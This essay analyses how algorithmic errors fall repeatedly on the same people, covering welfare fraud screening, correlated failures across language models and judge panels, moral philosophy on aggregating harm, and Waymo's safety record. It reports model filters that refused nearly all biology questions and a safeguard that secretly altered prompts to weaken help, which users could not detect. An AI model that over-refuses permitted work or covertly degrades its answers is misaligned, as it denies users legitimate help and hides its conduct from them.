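We can't tell from a group's error rate whether the same members are flagged each time. Suppose the department runs the original screening system on the same claimants every month for a year, producing 9,950 false flags a month and 119,400 in total. If the errors are independent, each honest claimant has a 1% chance of a false flag each month. If they are fully persistent, the system wrongly flags the same 9,950 people every month. The table also shows a mixed case, where half of each month's false flags fall on a fixed set of people and the other half fall at random on everyone else.

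| | Independent errors | Half persistent | Fully persistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| False flags in the year | 119,400 | 119,400 | 119,400 |
| Innocent people with at least one flag | about 113,000 | about 63,000 | 9,950 |
| Innocent people with three or more flags | about 205 | about 5,000 | 9,950 |
| Total harm, if it grows with the square of the number of flags | 132,534 | 779,400 | 1,432,800 |

The last row assumes that harm grows with the square of the number of flags a person receives, so one flag does one unit of harm, three do nine, and twelve do 144. On that assumption, fully persistent errors do about 10.8 times as much harm as independent ones at the same error rate.

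The square is only an illustration, and with an exponent of 1.5 the ratio is 3.3. If each flag does the same harm as the last, concentrating flags on the same people doesn't change the total harm. If nearly all the harm comes from the first accusation, persistent errors do less harm, because they affect 9,950 people instead of 113,000. So the department needs to find out how much harm a second and third investigation do to a household.

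Under the square rule, the system stops being worthwhile if a first false flag costs more than about £407 when errors are independent, or £38 when they are fully persistent. Both figures assume that each month's correct flags are still worth £1,000 each. A welfare charity and a department could agree on the harm of a single false flag but still disagree about deployment because they have different views on how likely errors are to fall on the same people again.

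Persistent errors are likely in practice because a claimant's circumstances usually change slowly, and a model that receives nearly the same data each month will usually give nearly the same answer. Persistence also makes the errors easier to fix. If the department records whom it has cleared and ignores new flags on them for a year, false flags fall from 119,400 to 9,950 when errors are fully persistent, but only to about 113,000 when they are independent. However, someone who starts cheating after being cleared may go unnoticed for a while.

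### Two welfare scandals and a travel-data exercise

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, mostly during the 2010s. The government has since recognised about 40,000 parents as victims. Officials often demanded a whole year's benefit back over a small mistake, such as a missing signature, and many families owed tens of thousands of euros. If officials decided that parents had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, they also refused them an ordinary repayment plan. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

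From 2013 the tax authority used a machine-learning risk model, trained on past applications, to pick out new ones for officials to check. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality discriminatory. However, many victims came under suspicion because officials were investigating their childminding agency, not because of a risk score. A better model would have led to fewer false suspicions, but the harsh repayment rules were a separate failure.

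In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that followed fixed rules. It compared claims with employers' records and could issue a fraud finding without human involvement. The state later reviewed 22,427 of those fully automated findings and concluded that 93% were wrong. In all, the agency wrongly accused around 40,000 people over about two years. It demanded repayment with penalties of up to four times the disputed benefit, and collected the money from wages and tax refunds. Michigan agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

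Some of MiDAS's errors came from a rule for averaging earnings. Employers reported earnings by quarter, and the system could spread them evenly over the weeks. If a worker earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other seven, the rule would assign about $462 to each week. The worker would then appear to have hidden income in every week of the claim. Running the check again would give the same wrong answer, and the same error would affect everyone who lost a job partway through a quarter.

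In 2025, the UK tax authority checked Child Benefit claims against flight records. These checks also relied on simple record matching and had a similar fault. A parent in Northern Ireland who regularly flies home through Dublin would appear to have emigrated after every trip. Unless the authority keeps a record of which families it has cleared, the same parent could repeatedly have to prove where they live.

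### When many systems make the same mistake

Someone wrongly refused by one bank can try another, but this helps only if the second bank's system doesn't make the same mistake. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed in theory that when several organisations adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even if it is more accurate for any one of them alone.

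Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested a milder kind of sharing, where models share training data. They use the term "systemic failure" for when every system a person deals with fails them. In one experiment, they used US census data to train models to predict people's employment, income and health insurance. The models were trained either on the same people's records or on separate samples. Sharing records barely changed error rates, but it generally increased the number of people for whom every model was wrong. The effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, which showed little sign of it.

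The results were mixed for shared foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. Image classifiers built on the same foundation model had fewer failures in common than classifiers trained from scratch. Bommasani and colleagues suspected that the foundation model's much broader training data had kept the classifiers from learning the quirks of a small dataset.

The next year, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, looked at commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. They compared three systems on each of eleven datasets. Multiplying the three error rates gives the share of cases that all three would get wrong if their errors were independent. These are four of the datasets:

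| Dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFDB (emotions in faces) | 28%, 34%, 39% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| DIGIT (spoken digits) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| YELP (sentiment of reviews) | 4%, 11%, 49% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| AMNIST (spoken digits) | 1.5%, 1.5%, 4.3% | 0.001% | 0.2% |

The most accurate systems failed on the same recordings most often, compared with what would be expected if their errors were independent. On AMNIST, independent errors would lead all three systems to fail together on fewer than one of the 30,000 recordings, but they did so on about 60. If those recordings came from a few speakers with an unusual accent, no voice assistant would work for those speakers, even though each company could truthfully advertise an accuracy above 95%.

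Improving one system often does little for people whom the other systems also fail. Across the cases where a system improved from one year to the next, 27% of its errors had been on examples that both of its rivals also got wrong, but only 10% of the errors it corrected were on such examples. When Amazon improved its analysis of Chinese restaurant reviews, none of its 303 corrections was on a review that both other systems had got wrong.

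### Shared errors among language models

Language models also share errors, including models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. Competition between developers may therefore not produce models different enough to help a user whom one model serves badly.

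Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, published in September, found the same in more recent models. They studied language models used as judges, which decide which of two answers is better. Developers often rely on several judges at once, on the assumption that one will catch another's mistakes. The paper measures how much independent information a panel provides:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

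Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. A panel of ten judges, built from five openly available models with two prompts each, had a ρ of 0.21, so it carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not make the panel equivalent to more than five independent judges.

A panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three competing companies, had a ρ of 0.56 and an effective number of 1.4. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. When one was wrong, there was roughly a 60% chance that another was wrong too, instead of about 8%. Asking a second top model to check the first therefore gives much less protection than you would expect from their accuracy alone.

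A more varied panel can be less accurate if its extra independence does not fully make up for its weaker members. On the same test, a mixed panel of eleven stronger and weaker models had an effective number of 3.8, but its majority vote was 91.5% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the majority vote of the three top models.

Estimates based on correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. All 67 models failed on 5.2% of the problems, whereas a statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Because 5.2% is only 17 problems, a few errors in the answer key would be enough to inflate it. But if the figure is right, no method of choosing among the models' answers could score above 94.8% on this test.

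Variety may be easier to find by comparing models' writing than by comparing their developers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how far a compression program could exploit patterns shared by two models' texts. Among 38 models, the pairs with the least similar writing by this measure had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the pairs with the most similar writing. The link was fairly weak once they controlled for ability and similarity of meaning, so a developer could use the measure to shortlist models but should still test them together.

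### Do shared errors show a shared fault?

Models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the data that Kim and colleagues used, adjusting for each question's difficulty. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and in some cases the models agreed slightly less than expected.

But researchers estimate difficulty from which questions the models get wrong. If all the models share a weakness, the affected questions will look hard and the models will look independent. Jo and colleagues showed this with OpenAI's models, which seemed uncorrelated when compared only with each other but became correlated as other companies' models were added. Hossain and colleagues avoided part of the problem by using the weaker models to estimate difficulty, and the correlation among the top models barely changed on their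 main test.

A similar doubt applies to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three language models on 568 forecasting questions. Forecasters who all sensibly give an event a 10% chance will all be wrong in the same direction if it happens. A high correlation could therefore come from surprising events as well as from shared flaws.

When every system fails the same person, the harm is the same whether their case is hard or the systems share a weakness, but the remedy differs. If a speaker's recordings are too noisy for anyone to understand, a different model won't help. Toups and colleagues looked at examples that all three commercial systems got wrong and had no difficulty labelling them, which suggests that many such failures are avoidable.

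### Does a shared algorithm exclude more people?

In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each used a language model to choose the top quarter of applicants for interview. If the firms' choices had been independent, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview anywhere. When the language models were chosen at random, the share was around 20%, although some of those applicants may have been poor candidates.

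In a larger test, *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) asked ten open models from ten developers to choose between pairs of invented applicants in 76 occupations. It counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually chose the rival. If each model's usual choice were an independent coin toss, about 1% of applicants would be excluded. The actual rate was 5.6% before post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, and 17.3% after it.

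Most of this increase probably reflects better judgement, since the post-trained models paid more attention to applicants' skills and experience. Bone and colleagues counted rejections, many of which may have been correct. But the models also became less favourable to older applicants, excluding 20.1% of those over 40 and 14.5% of younger ones, even though the researchers gave both groups the same qualifications. The higher error rate for older applicants and the agreement between systems make each other worse, because an older applicant who loses out to age bias at one firm is likely to meet the same bias at the next.

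Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that worries about exclusion are overstated. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. A firm whose first choice goes elsewhere hires the next person on its list, so rejection by one firm doesn't mean rejection by all. A shared algorithm changes which ten people miss out. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove in one algorithm than in ninety.

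The argument is convincing for a single round of hiring with a fixed number of jobs. It also shows a weakness in the simulations above, where firms never have to fill their vacancies. Kim and colleagues found something similar when they fixed the number of jobs. When all firms used the same model, applicants who were hired ended up with employers they liked better, because the favoured candidates had more offers to choose from.

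The argument is much less convincing for repeated hiring. If the ninety firms use the same ranking every year, the same ten people may be out of work for a decade, whereas varied algorithms would spread the unemployment across different people. The number of unemployed is the same either way, but ten years without work harms a person more than one year does. The argument also doesn't apply to decisions where places are not limited. If five agencies wrongly label a claimant a fraudster, no other claimant benefits.

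### The safeguards on Claude Fable 5

The filters around a language model can also concentrate errors on the same people. Anthropic said that filters triggered in less than 5% of Claude Fable 5 sessions on average, while Vals AI saw a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. Both figures can be correct, but any group of users who trigger the filters in nearly every session must then account for less than about 5% of all sessions.

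Test scores hid the concentration in the same way. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 75.14% on Vals AI's overall index when an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, answered the questions that Fable refused. Counting those refusals as failures lowered the score only slightly, to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the same change lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable fell from second place to 94th. A buyer who saw only the index would conclude that refusals hardly mattered, even though a scientist would run into them on a large share of questions.

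Much of this was deliberate. Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 because it was no longer confident that blocking a narrow set of weapons-related questions was enough, so the figures include correct interventions as well as mistaken ones. How much a mistaken intervention disrupted users depended on how they used the model. Opus answered automatically in Anthropic's own apps, but developers who connected their software directly to Fable got a refusal unless they had set up a replacement.

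A separate safeguard was meant to stop people from using Fable 5 to build rival frontier models. At first it worked in secret. Anthropic wrote in its system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, that it would limit Fable's effectiveness on such requests by methods that included altering the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal workings (Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

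Both percentages are small, but dividing one by the other shows that the safeguard could affect a large share of these organisations' traffic. If nearly all of the affected traffic came from them, and they used Fable as much as the average customer, the safeguard would affect at least 30% of their traffic. If they used it ten times as much, which is plausible for AI developers, the figure would be at least 3%. We can't tell which estimate is closer from Anthropic's two percentages alone, because they don't include how much these organisations used the model.

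Many of the affected organisations may have been the ones Anthropic wanted to stop. But a university team caught by mistake could not have known that the safeguard had intervened. The team might have concluded that Fable was bad at the task, or trusted poor results. Secrecy therefore makes errors more likely to persist, because the people affected can't report them.

Anthropic reversed the policy within two days of the launch. The changelog in its *System Card* (2026), dated 11 June, records the update to the safeguard and its description. Anthropic now sends flagged requests to an Opus model, as it does for biology and cybersecurity, and its apps tell the user. The revised description says that the safeguard should not affect "the vast majority of AI development or research", and no longer gives the 0.03% estimate. The change made mistakes visible and less harmful, but it also removed the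 only figures that gave outsiders some indication of how concentrated the mistakes were.

### Noisy rates and endless subgroups

A developer may agree that concentration matters but object that nobody can measure it reliably, because error rates for small groups are noisy. Suppose an auditor checks 100 groups of 1,000 honest claimants, and the true false positive rate is 1% in every group. By chance alone, two or three groups will show a rate of 1.7% or more, and a newspaper could report them as victims of a biased system.

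The number of possible groups is also very large. A developer could define more than 59,000 groups using some or all of just ten yes-or-no characteristics, such as whether someone is over 40, is a parent or rents their home. Any system will look unfair to some of these groups, and a developer can't correct for all of them at once.

The objection is right that searching through thousands of groups and reporting the worst one proves very little. An auditor can avoid this by choosing a few groups in advance, either because the law protects them or because there is a specific reason to expect errors. For example, an auditor could have suspected without making 59,000 comparisons that spreading quarterly earnings evenly would harm people who lost a job mid-quarter. If a wider search turns up an unexpected disparity, the auditor can test it on fresh data before anyone acts on it.

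A small sample can also hide a real disparity. If a group of 200 honest people has a true false positive rate of 3%, three times the average, an audit still has about a 6% chance of finding two or fewer false flags, which would make the group look normal. The Metropolitan Police's ten false facial recognition alerts left the same kind of doubt. When a sample is too small to detect a serious disparity, the auditor should say so instead of reporting no significant difference.

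Bommasani and colleagues suggest measuring failures for individuals as well as for groups. The individual measure doesn't require defining any groups. In the monthly screening example, the department could take the 9,950 honest people whom the system flagged in January and staff then cleared, and count how many the system flagged again in February. Independent errors would produce about 100 repeats, and fully persistent errors would produce 9,950. Even if only a tenth of the errors were persistent, there would be more than 1,000 repeats, far more than chance would explain. The test would take two months and wouldn't require collecting anyone's race, age or religion.

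This check requires staff to find out which flags were false, and it can't work for a decision that a person faces only once. Finding people whom several organisations have failed would mean linking the organisations' records, which is a risk to privacy. Counts of people whom every system fails are also unstable when such people are rare, as Bommasani and colleagues found in their experiments. Every statistical check will miss some concentrated errors, and the people affected will depend on an appeal to someone who has the authority to overrule the system and doesn't rely on the same data.

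## Whether gains to many can justify grave errors against a few

A system can make most people safer and still seriously harm a few who would have been fine without it. People who favour deploying such a system usually argue as follows:

1. Each person's harm counts equally, whoever they are.
2. The system causes less total harm than whatever it would replace.
3. Delay therefore costs lives, or allows other harm that the system would have prevented.

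### The cost of waiting

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American policy research institute, gave the clearest statement of this argument in a 2017 report on driverless cars. They modelled American road deaths under 500 sets of assumptions. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
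| Year the cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with the average human driver | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| Years until they cover 80% of American miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early-release scenario, the cars keep improving and are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. Early release saves more lives in the long term under all 500 sets of assumptions, though in some the difference is small.

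Very few of the 1.1 million lives are saved while the cars are only 10% safer. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If driverless cars covered 5% of miles and caused 10% fewer deaths per mile, they would save about 185 people a year. If they covered 80% of miles and caused 90% fewer deaths per mile, they would save about 26,600. The argument for early release therefore depends on how many more lives it saves in later years. Kalra and Groves assume that cars improve faster when they drive more miles, and an earlier start also gives people longer to replace their old cars. If developers could learn as much from simulations, or from test cars with a trained driver at the wheel, waiting would cause fewer deaths.

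Kalra did not conclude that companies should release cars as soon as they beat the average driver. A crash could cause a public backlash that halted the whole industry, so she thought the right moment was "probably somewhere in between" that point and near perfection. (Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a driverless vehicle company, when the report came out. RAND disclosed this and stated that he had no influence on it.)

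### Whether total harm falls

The second premise needs a fair comparison with current practice, which is harder to make than it looks. According to Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. A company could therefore make its cars look five times safer than human drivers just by choosing where they drive.

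Philip Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a law professor, also describe a "risk subsidy." Suppose a new driverless car has 10% fewer fatal crashes than the average car, but all the improvement comes from automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The computer driver might even be worse than a person driving the same car. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis of one automation feature for supervised driving, in which the estimated crash rate was 11% higher with the feature on than off, even though the cars did much better than the national average. Someone deciding whether to release the computer driver should compare it with a person driving an equally well-equipped car.

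A good safety record can also be a poor guide to future harm. Human drivers mostly make separate mistakes, while a faulty software update or a power cut that disables traffic signals could affect hundreds of driverless cars at once. Total harm might look low for years and then rise sharply in a day.

### Counting people equally without adding up their losses

Even if total harm falls, the first premise isn't enough to show that this makes deployment right, because you can count everyone equally without adding their losses together.

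The philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 that it is a mistake to add up harms to different people. Many people's mild headaches do not add up to a migraine for anyone, because nobody feels the total. Taurek thought a rescuer who could save either one stranger or five others could toss a coin, which would give all six an equal chance.

Taurek's view is hard to accept as a policy for roads, where it seems to leave a government with no reason to prefer 7,000 deaths a year to 37,000. But he allowed that a public rescue service could have a policy of saving the larger group if everyone had agreed to it before anyone knew which group they would be in. The policy would then have improved each person's chance of rescue, so it can be justified without appealing to the total number saved.

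T. M. Scanlon took a less extreme position in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Under his theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People can object to a principle only because of what it does to an individual, so we compare objections one person at a time. Scanlon imagines Jones, a technician who is getting painful electric shocks in a television station during a World Cup match. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast. Scanlon thinks we must rescue him however many people are watching, because no viewer would lose anything comparable to what Jones is suffering.

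When the losses are equally serious, Scanlon allows the number of people affected to decide, so a contractualist can support a driverless car that kills fewer people than human drivers do. The theory makes it much harder to justify a system that saves millions of people a few minutes each but occasionally kills someone, and many AI products are more like that system than like the car.

A system may cause some deaths while preventing others, which further complicates the decision. Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people in a city next year and driverless cars would kill 40. If only 5 of those 40 would have died anyway, the change saves 95 people and kills 35 who would otherwise have lived. An advocate would call this 60 lives saved. Someone who thinks killing a person is worse than failing to save one will want more net lives saved before accepting the change than someone who only compares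 totals. The difference between killing and failing to save seems more important for a manufacturer, whose cars would cause the deaths, than for a government, which has to permit one dangerous kind of driving or the other.

### Prospects beforehand or harm in the end

Contractualists disagree about when to compare people's objections to a policy. On the ex post view, which Scanlon originally held, objections depend on how badly the policy turns out for the people it affects worst. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) defends the ex ante view, on which objections depend on each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be unlucky.

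In Johann Frick's main example, a million children will die of a virus unless they are vaccinated, and only one of two vaccines can be made. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second fully protects 999,000 children but fails in the other 1,000, who die. If nobody can know which children it will fail, the second vaccine gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health. A parent could sensibly choose it, so Frick thinks it is permissible to make it. But if doctors already know that the 1,000 children have a gene that makes the second vaccine useless, making it would mean certain death for those children, and Frick would make the first. Someone who judges by outcomes would make the first vaccine in both cases, because dying is much worse than having a paralysed leg.

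The same disagreement applies to AI systems whose errors are predictable for some people. Suppose a telephone service that uses AI to give medical advice spares each of a million patients two days of pain a year, but its mistakes leave ten people permanently disabled. The mistakes might be equally likely for everyone, or they might all occur among 1,000 patients with a rare condition. Assume that the total relief from pain is worth more than the ten disabilities.

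| How to judge the service | Everyone has a 1 in 100,000 risk | 1,000 known patients have a 1 in 100 risk |
|---|---|---|
| Add up gains and losses | Deploy | Deploy |
| Each person's prospects beforehand | Deploy | Do not deploy for the 1,000 |
| Harm in the end | Do not deploy | Do not deploy |

An operator who knows who the 1,000 patients are can send them to a nurse, and this would be the better choice under all three methods if it were cheap. The methods lead to different choices when it is expensive. If protecting the 1,000 cost more than the harm it prevented, someone who adds up gains and losses would leave them at risk.

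*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (James 2012) describes the choice between the two views as a dilemma. Judging by outcomes makes it hard to justify most public policy, since almost any large road or vaccination programme will kill somebody. Judging by prospects may lead to the same decisions as ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which contractualists wanted to avoid. That worry is reasonable when everyone faces the same risk, but the table shows how judging by prospects and cost-benefit analysis lead to different decisions when some people face a much higher risk than others.

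A worse problem for the ex ante view is that prospects depend on what someone knows. A developer that never tests its system on patients with rare conditions can truthfully say it doesn't know who is at higher risk. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve have argued against judging by prospects in this way. Even if we can't name the victims, we may know there will be some, and that we would reject the policy if we knew who they were.

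Frick gives part of an answer by requiring each stage of a multi-stage policy to be justifiable when it happens. A lottery that picks people for forced medical experiments might improve everyone's prospects beforehand, if the experiments led to enough cures. But someone would then have to experiment on an identifiable person, and could not justify it to that person. By the same test, a welfare department that runs a fraud screen every month could not rely indefinitely on the equal risk that claimants faced in January, because by June it would know which innocent people the system kept flagging.

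The test still doesn't cover a developer who avoids learning about people's risks. The best version of the ex ante view would count everything the developer could learn about those risks at a reasonable cost, including the results of tests it chose not to run.

### Moving risk onto other people

Koopman and Widen make a practical version of the same objection, that total harm can fall while some groups face more danger. They quote the researcher Noah Goodall's example of a driverless car that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives overall, but pedestrians get none of the benefit of riding in it and never agreed to the extra risk. In a more extreme example of their own, road deaths fall by half but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus.

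Their list of people who need particular protection includes road workers, children, cyclists, people with disabilities and people with darker skin. A European Commission report on the ethics of driverless cars had already recommended in 2020 that no category of road user should face a greater risk, even if total risk fell.

Taken literally, a rule against raising any group's risk is too strict. It would block a car that halved total road deaths but raised one small group's annual risk of death from one in a million to two in a million. Koopman and Widen accept that avoiding risk transfer may mean giving up some of the technology's safety benefits. A regulator could reasonably allow a very small increase for one group, especially if the company was working to remove it, and still refuse a large one.

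Two standards of safety reflect this disagreement. The first is a positive risk balance, which means that a system causes less harm than human drivers would in comparable conditions. A German government ethics commission adopted this standard in 2017, and the country's car industry has used it since. The second is the absence of unreasonable risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) traces it to ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, which defines safety that way.

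A positive risk balance describes a whole fleet, while regulators usually look for unreasonable risk in one feature or behaviour at a time. American regulators consider how severe and likely the harm is, how useful the product is, and whether a better design is feasible. A car that saves many lives but drives through stop signs could have a positive risk balance and still pose an unreasonable risk that its maker should fix. Conversely, a car with no single glaring fault might crash slightly more often than human drivers in many different ways.

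Koopman and Widen therefore treat a positive risk balance as necessary but not sufficient. Koopman doesn't think the absence of unreasonable risk is sufficient either. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (2025), he suggests that in practice this standard means a car is "not dangerous enough to be recalled", and compares it to calling food non-toxic, which is not the same as calling it edible.

### Waymo's record to late 2026

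Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has the best evidence of a positive risk balance for any driverless car. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with the number that human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
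|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Injury crashes with pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crashes with cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Front-to-rear injury crashes between vehicles | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The counts include all crashes, whoever was at fault. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that the law requires, and anyone can download the data. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, also found a much lower crash rate for Waymo. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the study's figures as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

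These numbers answer part of Koopman and Widen's objection. On the streets where Waymo has made the comparison, pedestrians and cyclists benefit at least as much as everyone else. But the table has no row for road workers, police officers directing traffic or children near school buses. Waymo's cars also haven't driven enough miles to support a conclusion about deaths alone.

The comparison assumes that people would otherwise have driven the same miles themselves. If a passenger would have stayed at home or taken a bus, a Waymo ride may add to the danger on the road. Since Waymo's injury crash rate is 18% of the human rate, injury crashes would rise if more than about 82% of Waymo's miles were extra, including the miles its cars drive empty, which leaves a wide margin. Waymo's own estimate, that overall driving would have to increase by an unrealistic 80% or more before crashes rose, isn't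 quite right, because crashes could rise without a huge increase in overall traffic if enough of Waymo's miles were extra.

#### The freeway ban

Waymo began offering passengers freeway rides in California in November 2025. It paused freeway rides nationwide in May 2026, after cars entered construction zones, and gradually brought them back from late July (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some of the cars drove past signs saying a ramp was closed.

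The fixes did not work. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too, as Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

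Later that month Waymo announced two recalls, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Each appears to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Rivers (2026) gives the details in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One recall concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand, and Waymo had fixed the software before filing the notice. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, which its cars had entered eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November. There were no collisions or injuries. Waymo had no permanent fix by the end of the month, so it kept the cars off freeways.

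Waymo's cars have also repeatedly broken the law by passing school buses stopped with their lights flashing. The company finished installing a correction in November 2025. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, opened an inquiry a year later into whether the correction had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after the correction.

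#### What each side may conclude

Waymo's supporters can fairly conclude that taking its cars off city streets would probably lead to more injuries. California's decision is consistent with this, because it didn't change service on those streets. But the 82% figure covers only surface streets, so supporters can't use it to defend freeway driving. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison.

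The regulators can conclude that the cars had a specific, repeated fault that put construction workers at risk, and that Waymo had already tried and failed to correct it. The lack of injuries in the eleven incidents is not very reassuring, because in the next one a car could hit a worker at freeway speed. However, the incidents do not show that Waymo's freeway driving is more dangerous overall than a human's. Even showing that risk had moved onto road workers would require knowing how often human drivers enter closed lanes over the same distance, and how often they hit somebody.

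The state didn't need to settle that question to justify the ban. The danger and the group it threatened were both identifiable, and Waymo could avoid the danger by taking slower routes, which for passengers mostly meant a longer journey. That is a strong case for a restriction under the standard of unreasonable risk. Banning Waymo from city streets over the same fault would have been much harder to defend.

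Waymo's website says that the company uses a safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough, with the absence of unreasonable risk as the top-level goal. Waymo does not claim that its crash record alone settles that question. Miles driven with older software are also limited evidence about new software, as Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* argues that driving past a stopped school bus is a safety incident even if no one is hurt, and that companies need to address such "risk hot-spots" as well as improve average safety.

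### How much safer the public wants driverless cars to be

Surveys suggest that many people want much more than a positive risk balance. Koopman and Widen cite a survey in China by Peng Liu and colleagues, which found that a driverless car would have to be four or five times as safe as a human driver for its risk to be tolerable, and about a hundred times as safe to be broadly acceptable. Reimer expects similar demands in the United States, and told Sataua that robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" as they expand.

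Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes makes its cars about 5.6 times as safe as human drivers by that measure, and its 95% reduction in serious ones makes them about 19 times as safe. Both figures would meet Liu's lower standard but fall well short of the higher one. The comparison is rough because Liu's study concerned the risk of death.

These demands may look irrational, since refusing a car that is twice as safe means accepting more deaths. One explanation is overconfidence. Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan found in 2021 that Americans tend to consider themselves safer than the average driver, so a car that is only a little safer than average seems to them less safe than their own driving.

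A self-driving car that is safer than the average driver would still be more dangerous for some people, because the average includes drunk, exhausted and reckless drivers. If a careful driver has half the average risk, switching to a car that is 10% safer than average would raise their risk by 80%. That is a good reason for them not to buy the car, but a weaker reason to ban it, because other people on the road would still be safer if a drunk driver used it.

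People may also act differently from how they answer surveys. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week, so many people evidently find the risk acceptable. But those passengers chose to ride, perhaps because it is convenient. A regulator can't treat their choice as consent from the workers behind a lane closure, who didn't choose to be exposed to the risk.

### Compensation that could be paid and compensation that is

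Compensating the losers is one way to reconcile a lower total with fairness to them. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed that a change is an improvement if the winners *could* compensate the losers and still be better off. Cost-benefit analysis usually relies on this test, which does not require the winners to pay the compensation.

The fraud-screening system from earlier sections shows the difference. If each of its 4,500 correct flags is worth £1,000 and each of its 9,950 false flags does £300 of harm, the gains are £4.5 million and the losses just under £3 million. The department could pay every wrongly flagged household £300 and have about £1.5 million left. If it does, nobody need be worse off, assuming that £300 makes up for the harm and arrives in time. If it keeps the money, those households bear the harm while everyone else benefits from the savings.

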